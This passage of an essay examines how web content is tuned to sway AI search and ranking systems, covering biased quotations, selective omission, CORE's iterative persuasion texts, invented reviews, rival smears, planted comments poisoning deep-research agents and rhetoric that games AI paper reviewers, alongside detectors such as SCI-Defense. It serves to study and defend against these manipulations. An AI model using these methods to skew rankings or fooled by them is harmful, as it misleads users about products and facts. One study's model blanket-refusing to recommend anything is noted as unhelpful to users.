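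Researchers can measure how much a model's belief actually moves. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like? (2026)* has a model estimate the probability of a scientific hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity, as results from earlier studies come in. The effect of each result is the change in the log odds, which separates the model's response to the evidence from its prior belief. The quotation should have raised the log odds by 0.18 but raised them by 1.10, about six times as much.

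A ratio of 1.2 applies only to the presence of a quotation, and the quotation's content can justify a much higher one. If 80% of good purifiers but only 10% of poor ones could match version B's laboratory result, the ratio is 8, and a reader whose odds only triple has updated too little. Version C's tone has a ratio close to 1 because any company can easily sound confident, whatever it sells, so the tone should barely change the reader's odds.

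These ratios change when sellers respond to them. Suppose that word gets round about quotations, and that sellers of good and poor purifiers are equally likely to add them:

| Sellers without quotations who add them | Good pages with quotations | Poor pages with quotations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 1.20 |
| Half | 80% | 75% | 1.07 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Once every page has a quotation, the reader learns nothing from finding one. If the reader still triples its odds each time, every page gets the same boost, so the ranking is the same as it would be without any quotations, but the reader now thinks every purifier is better than it is. Sellers of poor purifiers may also add quotations first, since they have more to gain. If half of those without quotations add them while sellers of good purifiers do nothing, the ratio falls to 60/75, or 0.8, and a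 quotation becomes weak evidence against a product.

The ratio for a page without a quotation starts at 40/50, or 0.8, and in the table's example it stays there as long as any such pages are left. A seller who doesn't add a quotation is therefore at a disadvantage even with a perfectly calibrated reader, and at a much larger one with a reader that overrates quotations. This helps explain why sellers are unlikely to keep leaving quotations out, even though they gain less and less from adding them. Martinez reports that in C-SEO Bench, the gains shrank as more competitors used the same method.

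### Clear writing or an exploited bias

The case against faithful rewriting is that the company uses a feature of the writing because the AI reader overrates it. The company may know that a confident tone is no evidence of a purifier's quality. If the tone leads the reader to rank the second-best purifier above the best one, the user buys a worse product and the better rival loses a sale it had earned. This error is harder to find than a false claim because no single sentence on the page causes it.

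Defenders can answer that the company has only written clearly, which benefits every reader. Where this is true, it is a complete defence. The heading "How loud is it at night?" helps people and models find the noise level, and it would be perverse to ask a company to write worse because models favour good writing. Some technical safeguards against manipulation nevertheless treat faithful rewrites as attacks.

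But clarity doesn't account for much of the effect on rankings. In Nimase and colleagues' test, simple language and fluent wording barely improved a product's ranking, while quotations and an authoritative tone moved products up. A company that tunes its page for a ranking will end up with more quotations and a more authoritative tone. The clarity defence is stronger when a model writes an answer from several pages, since fluent wording did help there in 2023.

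Aggarwal and colleagues offer a different defence, that rewriting helps small businesses. Traditional search engines reward links and reputation, which large companies have and small ones can't easily get, whereas anyone can improve a page. When all five competing pages added citations, the fifth-ranked page did gain at the first one's expense. That is good if Google had ranked the fifth page too low for lack of links but bad if the page was worse, and the experiment didn't measure which was true. Small businesses will also lose the advantage if their larger rivals can pay for more rewriting.

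The last defence is that the bias is the reader's fault, which is about half right. Suppose an examiner gives higher marks for longer answers. The examiner is at fault and can correct this for every candidate at once, while a candidate who refuses to pad only loses marks. Similarly, the developer of an AI reader can correct its bias towards quotations for every text, while a company that refuses to add them only loses ground to competitors that all use them. It therefore makes sense to demand more of the developer. But a candidate who pads an answer still takes a place from someone who knew more, and the examiner's failure to notice doesn't by itself justify that.

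How much the company did to find the model's weakness also matters. Nobody could reasonably resent version C if the company simply writes that way. But if the company kept the tone because repeated tests showed that it led models to choose its purifier over better ones, the user has a complaint similar to the one about version F's hidden sentence. The complaint is weaker because anyone who opens the page can see all of it and find that the tone adds nothing. Version B is easier to defend, even if the company added the laboratory result purely to please a model, because the user would want the model to take that result into account.

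### Intent and mechanism

One possible way to distinguish optimization from manipulation is by intent alone, on the view that both work by the same mechanism. Nimase and colleagues come close to this view when they describe stylistic rewrites as raising visibility "without any adversarial intent". Martinez supports the claim about mechanism, since helpful rewrites and attacks share the same mathematical objective of making a page more visible.

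CORE is a good test of the part about intent. In the University of Illinois' *The Newest Techniques for Improving Visibility in LLM-Based Search*, CORE's developers recommend it to anyone who wants to influence where an item ranks, and treat it as one more technique like SEO and GEO. Martinez discusses the same method as a form of manipulation and notes that it can generate fabricated reviews. A seller who uses CORE and a seller who adds a real laboratory result both want a higher ranking, so their intent doesn't tell us which of them is manipulating the reader.

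A narrower kind of intent might work better, such as the intention to win regardless of the product's merits. This is close to Klenk's account and shares its drawback: an AI reader can't see such an attitude on a page. Nimase and colleagues had a model judge whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. At a setting that flagged 6% of the untouched descriptions, the judge flagged 76% of those with added quotations but only 10% of those with an authoritative tone. The same researchers had produced both sets for the same purpose, so the judge was evidently responding to the form of the text rather than the intent behind it.

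The claim about mechanism holds only at a coarse level. Version B's laboratory result raises the purifier's rank because it is evidence about the filter, and a company with a poor filter would have had a worse result to report. Version C's tone would help a poor purifier just as much as a good one. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. The claim is therefore nearly backwards, since sellers' intentions are mostly alike, while their methods differ in whether the effect depends on the product being any good.

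Martinez also looks for the difference in the text rather than in the wish for visibility. One test is whether a rewrite keeps the facts and qualifications true. Version C passes that test, but its tone still deserves almost no weight. Intent matters when we judge the company, but an AI reader has no reason to weigh the same sentence differently because of why the company chose it.

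## One-sided argument aimed at an AI reader

Version D of the purifier page promotes the purifier as quieter than one rival and cheaper than the other, but omits the rivals' cheaper filters and coverage of larger rooms. Everything on the page is true and visible, and both comparisons are good reasons to buy the purifier. If the page exploits an AI reader, it does so by selecting facts. But advocates have always selected facts that favor their side, and people usually accept this.

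### When the audience knows the role

A lawyer's brief argues for one side only. The judge knows this, reads the other side's brief as well, and decides between them. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers must still disclose a binding precedent that goes directly against their client if the other side has failed to mention it. When the other side is absent from a hearing and so can't answer, the rules require more candour, and lawyers must tell the judge every material fact they know, including those that hurt their client.

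An advertisement usually appears without a reply from competitors, but shoppers know who paid for it and make allowances. Courts rely on this when they permit puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to take as fact. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a US appeals court held that the slogan was puffery on its own. It became misleading when Papa John's used it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the slogan influenced what people bought.

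That reasoning depends on how the audience reacts, and AI readers can react differently from people. Nimase and colleagues found that an authoritative tone can move a product up a model's ranking. A shopper who would have laughed at "the ultimate purifier" may never see the phrase, only a higher-ranked product that the assistant describes in neutral words. If boasts affect rankings and rankings affect sales, the usual reason for ignoring puffery no longer holds.

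### What silence should tell a reader

Discounting involves more than a general distrust of sellers. A reader who knows that the author is selling something can also learn from what is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper starts at even odds on whether the purifier's filters cost less than a rival's. A company with cheaper filters would mention them in a comparison 90% of the time, and a company with dearer filters never would. The shopper reads a comparison that doesn't mention filters:

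new odds = 1 × 0.10 / 1.00 = 0.1

When the company doesn't mention cheaper filters, the probability that its purifier has them drops from 50% to about 9%. If companies with cheaper filters mentioned them only half the time, it would drop to 33%. A reader who ignores the omission stays at 50% and ranks the purifier too high.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers gain nothing by hiding bad news if they can't lie, disclosure is free, and every buyer assumes the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. Under those conditions, any seller whose product is better than the worst gains by revealing the facts. Real buyers are less suspicious, and a real seller may omit a fact because it seems unimportant. But the result explains why the same page can exploit one reader and be harmless to another. The omissions in Version D would have little effect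 on a reader that asked why a comparison of purifiers didn't mention filters.

### Withholding a relevant truth

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons. In his example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view, but she thinks they would mislead him. She therefore withholds them and gives him only sound arguments for a conclusion she sincerely believes.

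Breakey thinks this usually wrongs Bob, even if Anna is right about abortion. Bob would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant, and Anna has secretly made part of that decision for him. His new belief is also fragile, because he may come across the missing facts later without knowing how to answer them. Anna's method fails Breakey's "sunlight test", since it wouldn't work if Bob understood what she was doing and had to agree to it.

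Breakey limits the charge in several ways. Anna may put her best points first, and she may leave things out of a short conversation for lack of time, though that excuse weakens as the conversation gets longer. Mentioning a fact only in the small print to hide it still counts as suppression. Above all, Anna's silence isn't this kind of manipulation if Bob has a compelling reason to expect it. Breakey therefore exempts salespeople and politicians whose audiences expect a partisan case, though they still mustn't lie.

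The purifier company could be in almost the same position as Anna. It may sincerely believe its purifier is the best for a small bedroom, and worry that shoppers would give too much weight to the price of filters. Lack of space is a poor excuse, because a web page has room for another sentence. The company's best defence is that people who open a manufacturer's page know whose page it is.

That defence weakens when an assistant reads the page and passes on its comparisons. The user gets an answer from an adviser that seems neutral, and has no strong reason to suspect it left out the price of filters. Breakey discusses a similar difficulty with a best friend who sells cars. You might expect them to put the friendship before the job and tell you about the car's faults. The assistant is like a friend who doesn't sell cars but got all their information from someone who does, and didn't tell you.

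Responsibility then depends on why the company wrote the comparison. If it wrote an ordinary advertisement for shoppers and an assistant happened to repeat it, most of the blame belongs to the assistant's developer, who could have made the assistant say "according to the manufacturer". If the company chose these two comparisons because tests showed that assistants repeat them without asking about anything else, it deliberately took advantage of a reader that doesn't discount a seller's claims.

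### Whether AI readers make the allowance

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models react when a seller leaves out something the user needs to know. They wrote 600 shopping requests, each with preferences and firm requirements, in six categories, including air purifiers and office chairs. For each request, they collected candidate products and web sources, and gave the products invented names. They then picked products that were worse than the best choice, often because these failed a firm requirement. For one of these products at a time, they replaced a single source with a page supposedly written by the seller.

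In one version of the page, a "selective comparison note", the seller hides the product's relevant limitation, adds phrases that sound like evidence but support nothing, and makes the product prominent. A control version uses the same ten-line layout but states the limitation and makes only supported claims. All other sources are truthful. The table shows how often the inferior product reached the model's top three.

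| Model | Original source | Truthful rewrite | Selective comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.8% | 8.1% | 82.2% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.4% | 12.7% | 91.6% |

The truthful rewrite barely changed the rankings, which is the right result when a page honestly describes a product that doesn't suit the user. These models could evidently use the limitation when the seller stated it, but they rarely made up for its omission, even though they had truthful sources to compare. The selective comparison also contained empty evidence, so its figures don't isolate the effect of omission. But a question-and-answer page that hid the limitation without adding such evidence did nearly as well, at 81% to 89%.

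The inferior product often reached the top three even when Gemma's answer identified the flaw. This happened in 59% of those cases, compared with 93% when the answer missed it. A human buyer who noticed that a chair was too wide for the room would probably not put it on a shortlist of three.

The most effective remedy that Wen and colleagues tried was to have the model check the important claims about each product against supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking the products. Averaged over eight realistic kinds of misleading page, this cut the inferior product's share of top-three places from 78% to 39% with Qwen, but only from 91% to 73% with Devstral. Asking only for reasons and citations raised the share slightly with both models. Filtering out instructions to the AI made little difference, because most of these pages rely on evidence, not commands.

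These are mid-sized models that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial systems may discount one-sided arguments more. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did only slightly better. Its average rose from 4.6% under the truthful rewrite to 72.6% under the misleading ones.

### The car hose that went from tenth to first

A company that knows its product wrote Version D. A program can also write an argument using only information about what changes the ranking, as CORE does, the method that did so well on live web pages. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, developed CORE partly out of concern for small businesses. They found that models mostly keep the order in which a search engine lists products, so a product at the bottom of the list has almost no chance of being recommended.

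CORE starts with the last product in the list and the ranking the seller wants. One language model drafts an explanation of why a user might rank the products that way. CORE adds this draft to the product's description and asks the ranking model for a new list. If the new list isn't close enough to the seller's ranking, CORE revises the draft and tries again. A "reasoning" text explains the choice step by step, while a "review" text presents the same reasoning as a customer's account of buying the product. Across four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, the more effective kind of text moved the last product to first place in 80.3% of trials and into the top three in 86.6%.

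*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a car engine hose that ranked tenth out of ten for the query "PCV valve hose". After a program revised the hose's review text over three rounds, the hose ranked first. The program had added several paragraphs in which a customer explains what they needed, describes testing the hose against others, and ends with a recommendation. The customer also complains that one named rival kinked and another failed in high heat.

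The customer didn't exist, and no one had run the tests. So the example shows the power of invented evidence as much as that of argument, and it doesn't show how much an honest case for the hose would have swayed the model. The step-by-step structure may still matter by itself, because it gives the model a finished comparison to adopt instead of making its own.

### Scoring a text for persuasion

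Yu and colleagues built SCI-Defense to detect such texts. They ask whether a text is "written to inform a buyer, or to win an argument with the ranker". A language model scores each product description from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices. Its instructions include an acceptable and a manipulative example of each device.

| Device | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | One certification, stated plainly | A pile of certifications and expert endorsements |
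| Social proof | An ordinary star rating | "10,000+ buyers can't be wrong" |
| Scarcity and urgency | The delivery time | "Only 3 left", so order now |
| Comparative claims | A neutral comparison of specifications | Running down a rival |
| Narrative purposiveness | A description of features | Steps that lead to a verdict, such as "rank it first" |

The system calculates a weighted average of the five scores. If the highest score, m, is at least 0.65, it also calculates

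0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

and uses whichever result is larger. A product whose result reaches 0.55 goes to the bottom of the ranking. The hose scored 0.9 for its guided narrative, 0.8 for its comparisons and 0 for everything else. Its weighted average was only 0.34, but the formula gave 0.65, so the system moved it back to tenth place. In practice one device scored at 0.8 is enough, and the system can tell the seller which device it was.

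Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 CORE texts, one reasoning text and one review text for each of 576 queries. It caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the review texts, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 original descriptions and web passages. Of the 467 texts that had lifted a product or page into the top three, it stopped 449. In a smaller comparison, having a model paraphrase every description stopped almost as many texts as SCI-Defense did, but it pushed 4.0% of the unaltered products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

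CORE texts are much longer than ordinary descriptions, so a length limit would have caught most of them too. The judge evidently detects more than length, because it still separated the two groups well when Yu and colleagues compared texts of equal length. When they cut the CORE texts to the length of an ordinary description, most of the advantage disappeared. The shortened texts reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length, but most of those that still succeeded got past the detector.

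The system was also weaker on informational web pages, where it caught only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the review texts, compared with 98% and 100% for products. An argument that one page explains a medical term better than another sounds less like a sales pitch and seldom includes attacks on rivals. This part of the test is small, and only 30 of its texts moved a page up into the top three.

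### Persuasion without an argument

SCI-Defense rarely detects some of the methods in Aggarwal and colleagues' original study. It flagged 2.1% of descriptions rewritten in an authoritative tone and 2.7% of those with made-up statistics, barely above its rate for ordinary descriptions. It also flagged only one of 120 texts that listed every possible use and user of a product, such as cars, motorcycles, professional mechanics and weekend hobbyists. These lists contain nothing that the judge would classify as persuasion, yet they improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries.

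One reason is that the judge doesn't check whether claims are true. Yu and colleagues designed it this way to protect honest sellers, whose listings are full of specifications and suggested uses. They conclude that a platform needs a second check that compares claims with the user's query and the rest of the catalogue. Such a check might flag a listing that claims a hose fits every vehicle ever made.

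The researchers also have a commercial connection to the subject. The paper lists TopCited.ai among its affiliations, and Yu and colleagues report that the company already uses SCI-Defense. The University of Illinois lab where most of them work describes TopCited.ai as a GEO platform that applies CORE and was built from the lab's research. The same lab developed both the attack and the defence, and a company connected with it sells help with visibility. University of Illinois' *CORE Explained* describes the method's reasoning texts as "comparative reasoning that helps the LLM when it ranks", while SCI-Defense classifies the same kind of text as an attack.

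This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the researchers report many of the system's failures. But a GEO company could use a detector either to identify manipulative text and refuse to publish it for clients, or to revise the text until the detector no longer flagged it. Independent tests on texts from other sources would therefore be more useful than further tests on CORE.

### Can honest advocacy fail the test?

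When Yu and colleagues removed authority from the five devices, the share of ordinary descriptions that the system wrongly flagged fell from 1.2% to 0.5%, and it caught just as many CORE texts, so most of the false alarms came from appeals to authority. Some of those sellers may have had several certifications and listed them all. A purifier with genuine safety, energy and allergy certificates gives the user more reason to buy it than a purifier with one, but the judge is more likely to flag its page as manipulation.

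Honest comparisons also risk a high score for narrative purposiveness. Suppose the purifier company tells readers to measure their bedroom, check whether noise wakes them, and choose this model if the room is under 30 square metres and they sleep lightly. Otherwise, it recommends the rival for larger rooms. The judge might well score this comparison high because it guides readers' reasoning to a verdict, but it is more useful to the shopper than any of the six versions of the page.

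Version D, by contrast, would probably pass. Its two comparisons are neutral statements about noise and price, which the judge's instructions treat as acceptable. The judge receives the rivals' names but not their descriptions, so it can't detect that the comparison omits filters and room sizes. The detector could demote a seller who argues openly and fairly, but miss one who leaves out half the comparison in neutral language.

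The low false positive rate leaves open how often the judge would flag honest advocacy, because the test included little of it. Yu and colleagues counted every original listing and passage as honest, and most of these describe a product or subject with little argument. The results show that the judge can tell CORE's arguments from ordinary descriptions. To show that it can also tell bad arguments from good ones, the researchers would need a third group of texts that argue just as forcefully but are accurate and mention the product's weaknesses, much like the truthful rewrites in SafeGEO.

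An argument can inform its reader and still be written to win. A lawyer writes a brief to win, and a good judge still learns from it. If a reader weighs evidence well, informing it is often the best way to win the argument. An attempt to win is a reason to look for what the advocate left out, but it isn't a fault in itself.

### Papers reworded for AI reviewers

Scientists have a more ambiguous role than salespeople. They want their papers accepted, and reviewers expect them to present their work favourably but also to admit its limits. An author who overstates a result can't excuse it by pointing out that everyone knows authors are partisan.

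Several studies from 2025 and 2026 raised AI reviewers' scores without hidden text. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Du that restyling a paper's title can change the score a model gives the same abstract. It also describes experiments in which Li and colleagues raised scores substantially by repeatedly paraphrasing, rewriting and overclaiming. Baumann and colleagues call a broader version "paper laundering", in which a model rewrites the whole paper to score better with an AI reviewer but adds no experiments. According to *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), this method achieves limited gains and doesn't separate changes in presentation from changes in scientific content.

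Gal used a stricter method, giving a model a passage, earlier rewrites of other wordings, and the scores those rewrites had earned. The model had to work out which features of the writing went with high scores, then produce new versions that preserved the meaning exactly. Kaneko's 2026 method also searches for rewrites of an abstract that keep its meaning and raise its score.

Part of the gain from such a search can be luck. If an AI reviewer's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 0.8 points above the average. A new reviewer would repeat a gain only if the wording had caused it. Gal therefore also tried the rewrites with different reviewing instructions. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* deals with the problem by keeping every rewrite in the results, including those that lowered the score.

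That study holds the methods and reported evidence fixed but lets captions, transitions and interpretations change. Rewording an interpretation can change the argument. Suppose 12 of 20 patients improved with a drug and 9 of 20 improved without it. One version of the paper concludes that the drug "shows clear promise", and another that the difference may well be due to chance. Both contain the same data, but readers learn how little the data prove only from the second. An author who picks the first because an AI reviewer scores it higher has chosen the paper's claim to suit a weakness in the reviewer. The harm continues after the review, since doctors and other scientists will read the published conclusion.

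Conference rules are unclear on this. Baumann and colleagues' rewriting did not violate conference policies, according to *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, but the NeurIPS ban on "other attempts to manipulate reviewing" might cover a paper that its authors tuned against a model. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because a paper that a program has polished through many rounds can look just like one that a careful colleague has edited. It would be easier to check whether the conclusions match the results, which reviewers are supposed to do anyway.

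### Optimizing away suspicion

In *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization* (GEO), Huang, Cheng and Zeng (2026) argue that most existing GEO methods can lower the quality of content and make consumers more sceptical. They start from the persuasion knowledge model, a theory in consumer research which holds that people learn to recognise persuasion tactics and use that knowledge to resist them. Their method looks for changes to a page's text that improve its ranking and make readers less likely to feel that someone is trying to manipulate them, while preserving quality and factual consistency.

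The search uses Langevin dynamics, a technique borrowed from physics. The program represents the text as numbers and gives it an "energy", which is lower the better the text meets the method's goals. It then takes many small steps of roughly this form:

new text = old text − step size × slope of the energy + random noise

The slope moves the text towards lower energy, and the noise helps it avoid getting stuck on the first slight improvement.

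This proposal is more honest than CORE, which includes reviews from invented customers, because it requires factual consistency. A company might also reduce suspicion legitimately by removing boasts and false urgency, so that readers trust the page more because it is more trustworthy.

But a page can lose the signs of manipulation without becoming any fairer. The company still aims to win the ranking, and suspicion leads human readers to discount its claims. If a program lowers their suspicion while leaving the selection of facts just as one-sided, it removes the protection that made one-sided advertising acceptable. The method would also struggle to pass Breakey's sunlight test, because few companies would want to state at the top of a page that they had adjusted the wording until readers stopped suspecting them.

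Such a search could produce a page like Version D. Its facts are correct and its tone is mild, so few readers would suspect manipulation. Mentioning that rivals have cheaper filters and cover larger rooms might make the page look even more candid, but the purifier would probably lose some recommendations, and the program would have to balance the two. The goals of ranking, low suspicion and factual consistency don't require the company to restore the missing facts.

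A better goal would be for readers to be as suspicious of the page as it deserves. The company could name itself as the source, decide in advance which limitations the page must mention, and let the program improve only the rest. The company might gain little from this, just as the sellers gained little from SafeGEO's truthful rewrites. But those products were poor matches for what the users had asked for, so an honest page shouldn't have helped them.

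## Invented evidence and sources that only seem independent

Version D leaves out facts that a careful reader could find elsewhere, while Version E invents a lung specialist. The invention is plainly dishonest, but it is less obvious why a company would make up a witness when it could simply lie about its product, or how much a made-up witness influences an AI reader.

### Lies, witnesses and crowds

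The simplest kind of invention is a false statement, such as a claim that the purifier runs at 20 decibels when it runs at 28. A fabricated witness is someone who seems to vouch for the product but never did, like version E's specialist or a customer who never bought a purifier. False independence means spreading one party's message over many pages that seem to come from unconnected people, and it doesn't require any false sentences. If the company secretly owns five blogs about sleep, and each gives the correct noise level and recommends the purifier, the only falsehood is the impression that five people reached the same view separately.

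A company's praise for its own purifier has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the company would praise the purifier whether or not it was good. Praise from a specialist who tests many purifiers and recommends only the good ones deserves far more weight, so a company that invents such a specialist gets that weight for its own opinion. The invented specialist is also harder to disprove than a false noise figure. Anyone with a sound meter can test the figure, but a reader who finds no trace of the specialist can't easily tell whether she is fictional or just obscure.

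Invented evidence can include the names of real people. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a research institute, with papers and a list of experts who had never agreed to appear on it. OpenAI says the institute promoted a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia and denigrated Western countries. The operation's posts reached few people, but its method would defeat a simple check, because an AI reader that looked up the experts would find real people with real credentials. The AI would also have to check whether the experts had ever mentioned the institute themselves.

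### False claims about rivals

An advocate can also invent evidence against competitors. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) put pages for fictional cameras on their own website. They then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Without manipulation, Copilot recommended a fictional camera in 34.0% of trials and a real one in 57.9%. Manipulative text raised the fictional camera's rate to 59.4%. The real camera's rate could stay the same, and did, because Copilot could recommend more than one camera.

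Most of the search experiments relied on embedded instructions like the one in version F, so they show little about invented evidence by itself. A test with plugins, add-on tools that a model chooses by reading their descriptions, is more relevant. Describing a news plugin as "the best source of news on the internet" did not sway the models. An attack that accused the makers of rival plugins of human trafficking and money laundering was far more effective, and attacks made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its competitors. Nestaas and colleagues conclude that wildly exaggerated claims can work without an instruction. However, their printed example ends with an instruction to use only the attacker's plugin, so it doesn't clearly separate the effect of the claims from that of the instruction. The models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are also old.

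The accusation can appear on a different page from the one it benefits. In another test, Bing read text on one news site that described a different outlet, the fictional Nachmittag Post, as the only trustworthy one. This worked in at most 25% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% when the text was on the promoted page. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer never mentioned the site that carried the text. A company that had a rival smeared in this way could plausibly deny involvement.

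Rivals have an incentive to retaliate. Nestaas and colleagues found that an attack usually benefited the page that contained it, whatever the other pages did, but that all the pages tended to lose when every one contained an attack. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything, which may be the safest response to four dishonest sellers but doesn't help a user who needs a camera.

### Five reports and five copies

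False independence works because agreement between independent sources really is strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester praises 80% of good purifiers and 40% of poor ones. Praise from one tester then has a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader who starts at even odds and finds five favourable reports by testers who worked separately can multiply the ratios:

new odds = 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

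Five independent favorable reports, each doubling the odds that the purifier is good, raise the probability from 50% to 97%. If one tester wrote a report and four websites copied it, the copies add no evidence, because they would exist whether or not the tester was right. The odds should then be 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the company wrote the original, the probability should stay at 50%, because the company would have praised the purifier whether or not it was good.

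A reader that counts pages reaches 97% every time. It will also rank products wrongly. A rival with favourable reports from three independent testers should get odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, but this reader ranks it below a purifier with one report and four copies of that report.

An AI reader often can't tell whether pages share an origin, but even a slight suspicion should make a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company planted every page the reader found, and that it is equally likely to do this for a good purifier as for a poor one. If all n pages are favourable, then

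new odds = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4ⁿ)

| Pages found, all favourable | Reader that counts pages | Reader that allows for planting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 66% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 52% |

After the first handful of pages, more praise makes the second reader less confident. Twenty real testers would almost never agree completely, even about a good purifier, so perfect agreement suggests that somebody arranged it. A few critical reviews would make the favourable ones more believable. The exact figures depend on the invented numbers, but treating each new page as independent evidence is a mistake whatever the numbers are.

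### Do AI readers count pages?

CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, argues that AI systems mistake volume for corroboration. Its example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which spreads false claims through 150 websites in 46 languages. The best direct measurements only partly support this argument. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented six similar topics and published between 1 and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese media site. Ten AI search platforms cited the single article 24 times and the set of twenty 128 times, so twenty times as many articles brought only about five times as many citations. Each quantity also had its own topic, so differences between topics may have affected the counts. A citation also doesn't show that the system became more confident in a claim.

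The choice of website seemed to matter more. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching articles and put one of each pair on a site that AI platforms often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site always showed up first. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any platform cited one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week. These systems evidently don't count every page equally. But a preference for certain websites offers little protection when anyone can post on them, and 15 of the 22 publishing sites that Liu and colleagues tested let new users open an account and post fairly easily.

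### A concept invented for the test

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues invented a concept, a product and a stance on a familiar question of opinion. They published an article about each on nine websites, with distinctive phrases and figures they could recognise later, and queried the ten platforms every day for a week.

| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
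|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns cover only the platforms that cited an article, from the day they first did so. Over the whole week and all topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

Planting therefore mostly failed for the product and the opinion. The opinion question already had plenty of discussion online, so the new articles had to compete with older ones. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, so the platforms could only use the planted articles or report that they had found nothing. But the topics also differed in other ways, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to know which difference mattered. When they tried ten more invented topics, including products and foods, at least one platform repeated planted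 details for nine of them, and 28.8% of all answers contained a planted detail. The company that makes a real purifier has many rivals with their own pages, so it should probably expect results closer to those for the opinion question.

The measurements don't distinguish an answer that endorses the concept from one that says a single new article mentions it. The second answer would be a good one. An AI reader that finds only one source for an idea should use that source if it seems relevant, and tell the user there is only one.

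Vendors also sell this kind of planting. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a fictional research technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five websites, using accounts that had earlier posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. A reader that counted accounts or websites would have mistaken one customer's text for the work of several people. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

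### One comment on a popular page

A planted comment can seem credible because it appears in a community with a reputation for being mostly honest. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied deep-research agents in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. These AI readers run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations. The study put 176 questions to three open-source agents, on 11 topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites with user-written content, mainly Reddit.

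Differently worded questions often led to the same page, so running many searches may not protect an agent from a single bad source. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An advocate who finds such a page can influence many answers with one comment.

To test this without misleading real people, Zhang and colleagues intercepted search results before they reached the agent and inserted about 13 words recommending something fictional into the extract from one popular page. The agents named it in 22% to 37% of all reports, and in 38% to 51% of those for which the search had returned the altered page. In one case, the added sentence advised readers to choose a restaurant called Sol Azteca for the best Mexican food near Austin. The agent's report described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended", which made one stranger's comment sound like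 a general opinion.

The agents used GPT-4o-mini, which is well behind current models, and moderators might have deleted a real comment before an agent found it. Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without posting false recommendations publicly. They found that 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research went to user-written pages, but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that advocates were already targeting it and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions about supplements, and in 10% of its reports, one agent recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

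Ignoring all user-written pages would stop these attacks. It barely lowered an automatic score of one agent's reports, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score measures what is lost. Real customers who have slept next to a purifier for a year are among the few independent sources a shopper can find, and attackers have a reason to plant a fake comment only because comments from such customers are useful.

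### A sanctioned foundation in AI answers

Governments have used the same methods for political ends. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group. According to Euronews (2026), the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Researchers at the British think tank Demos took 50 propaganda claims from ten of the foundation's articles and collected 3,000 answers about them from five AI models.

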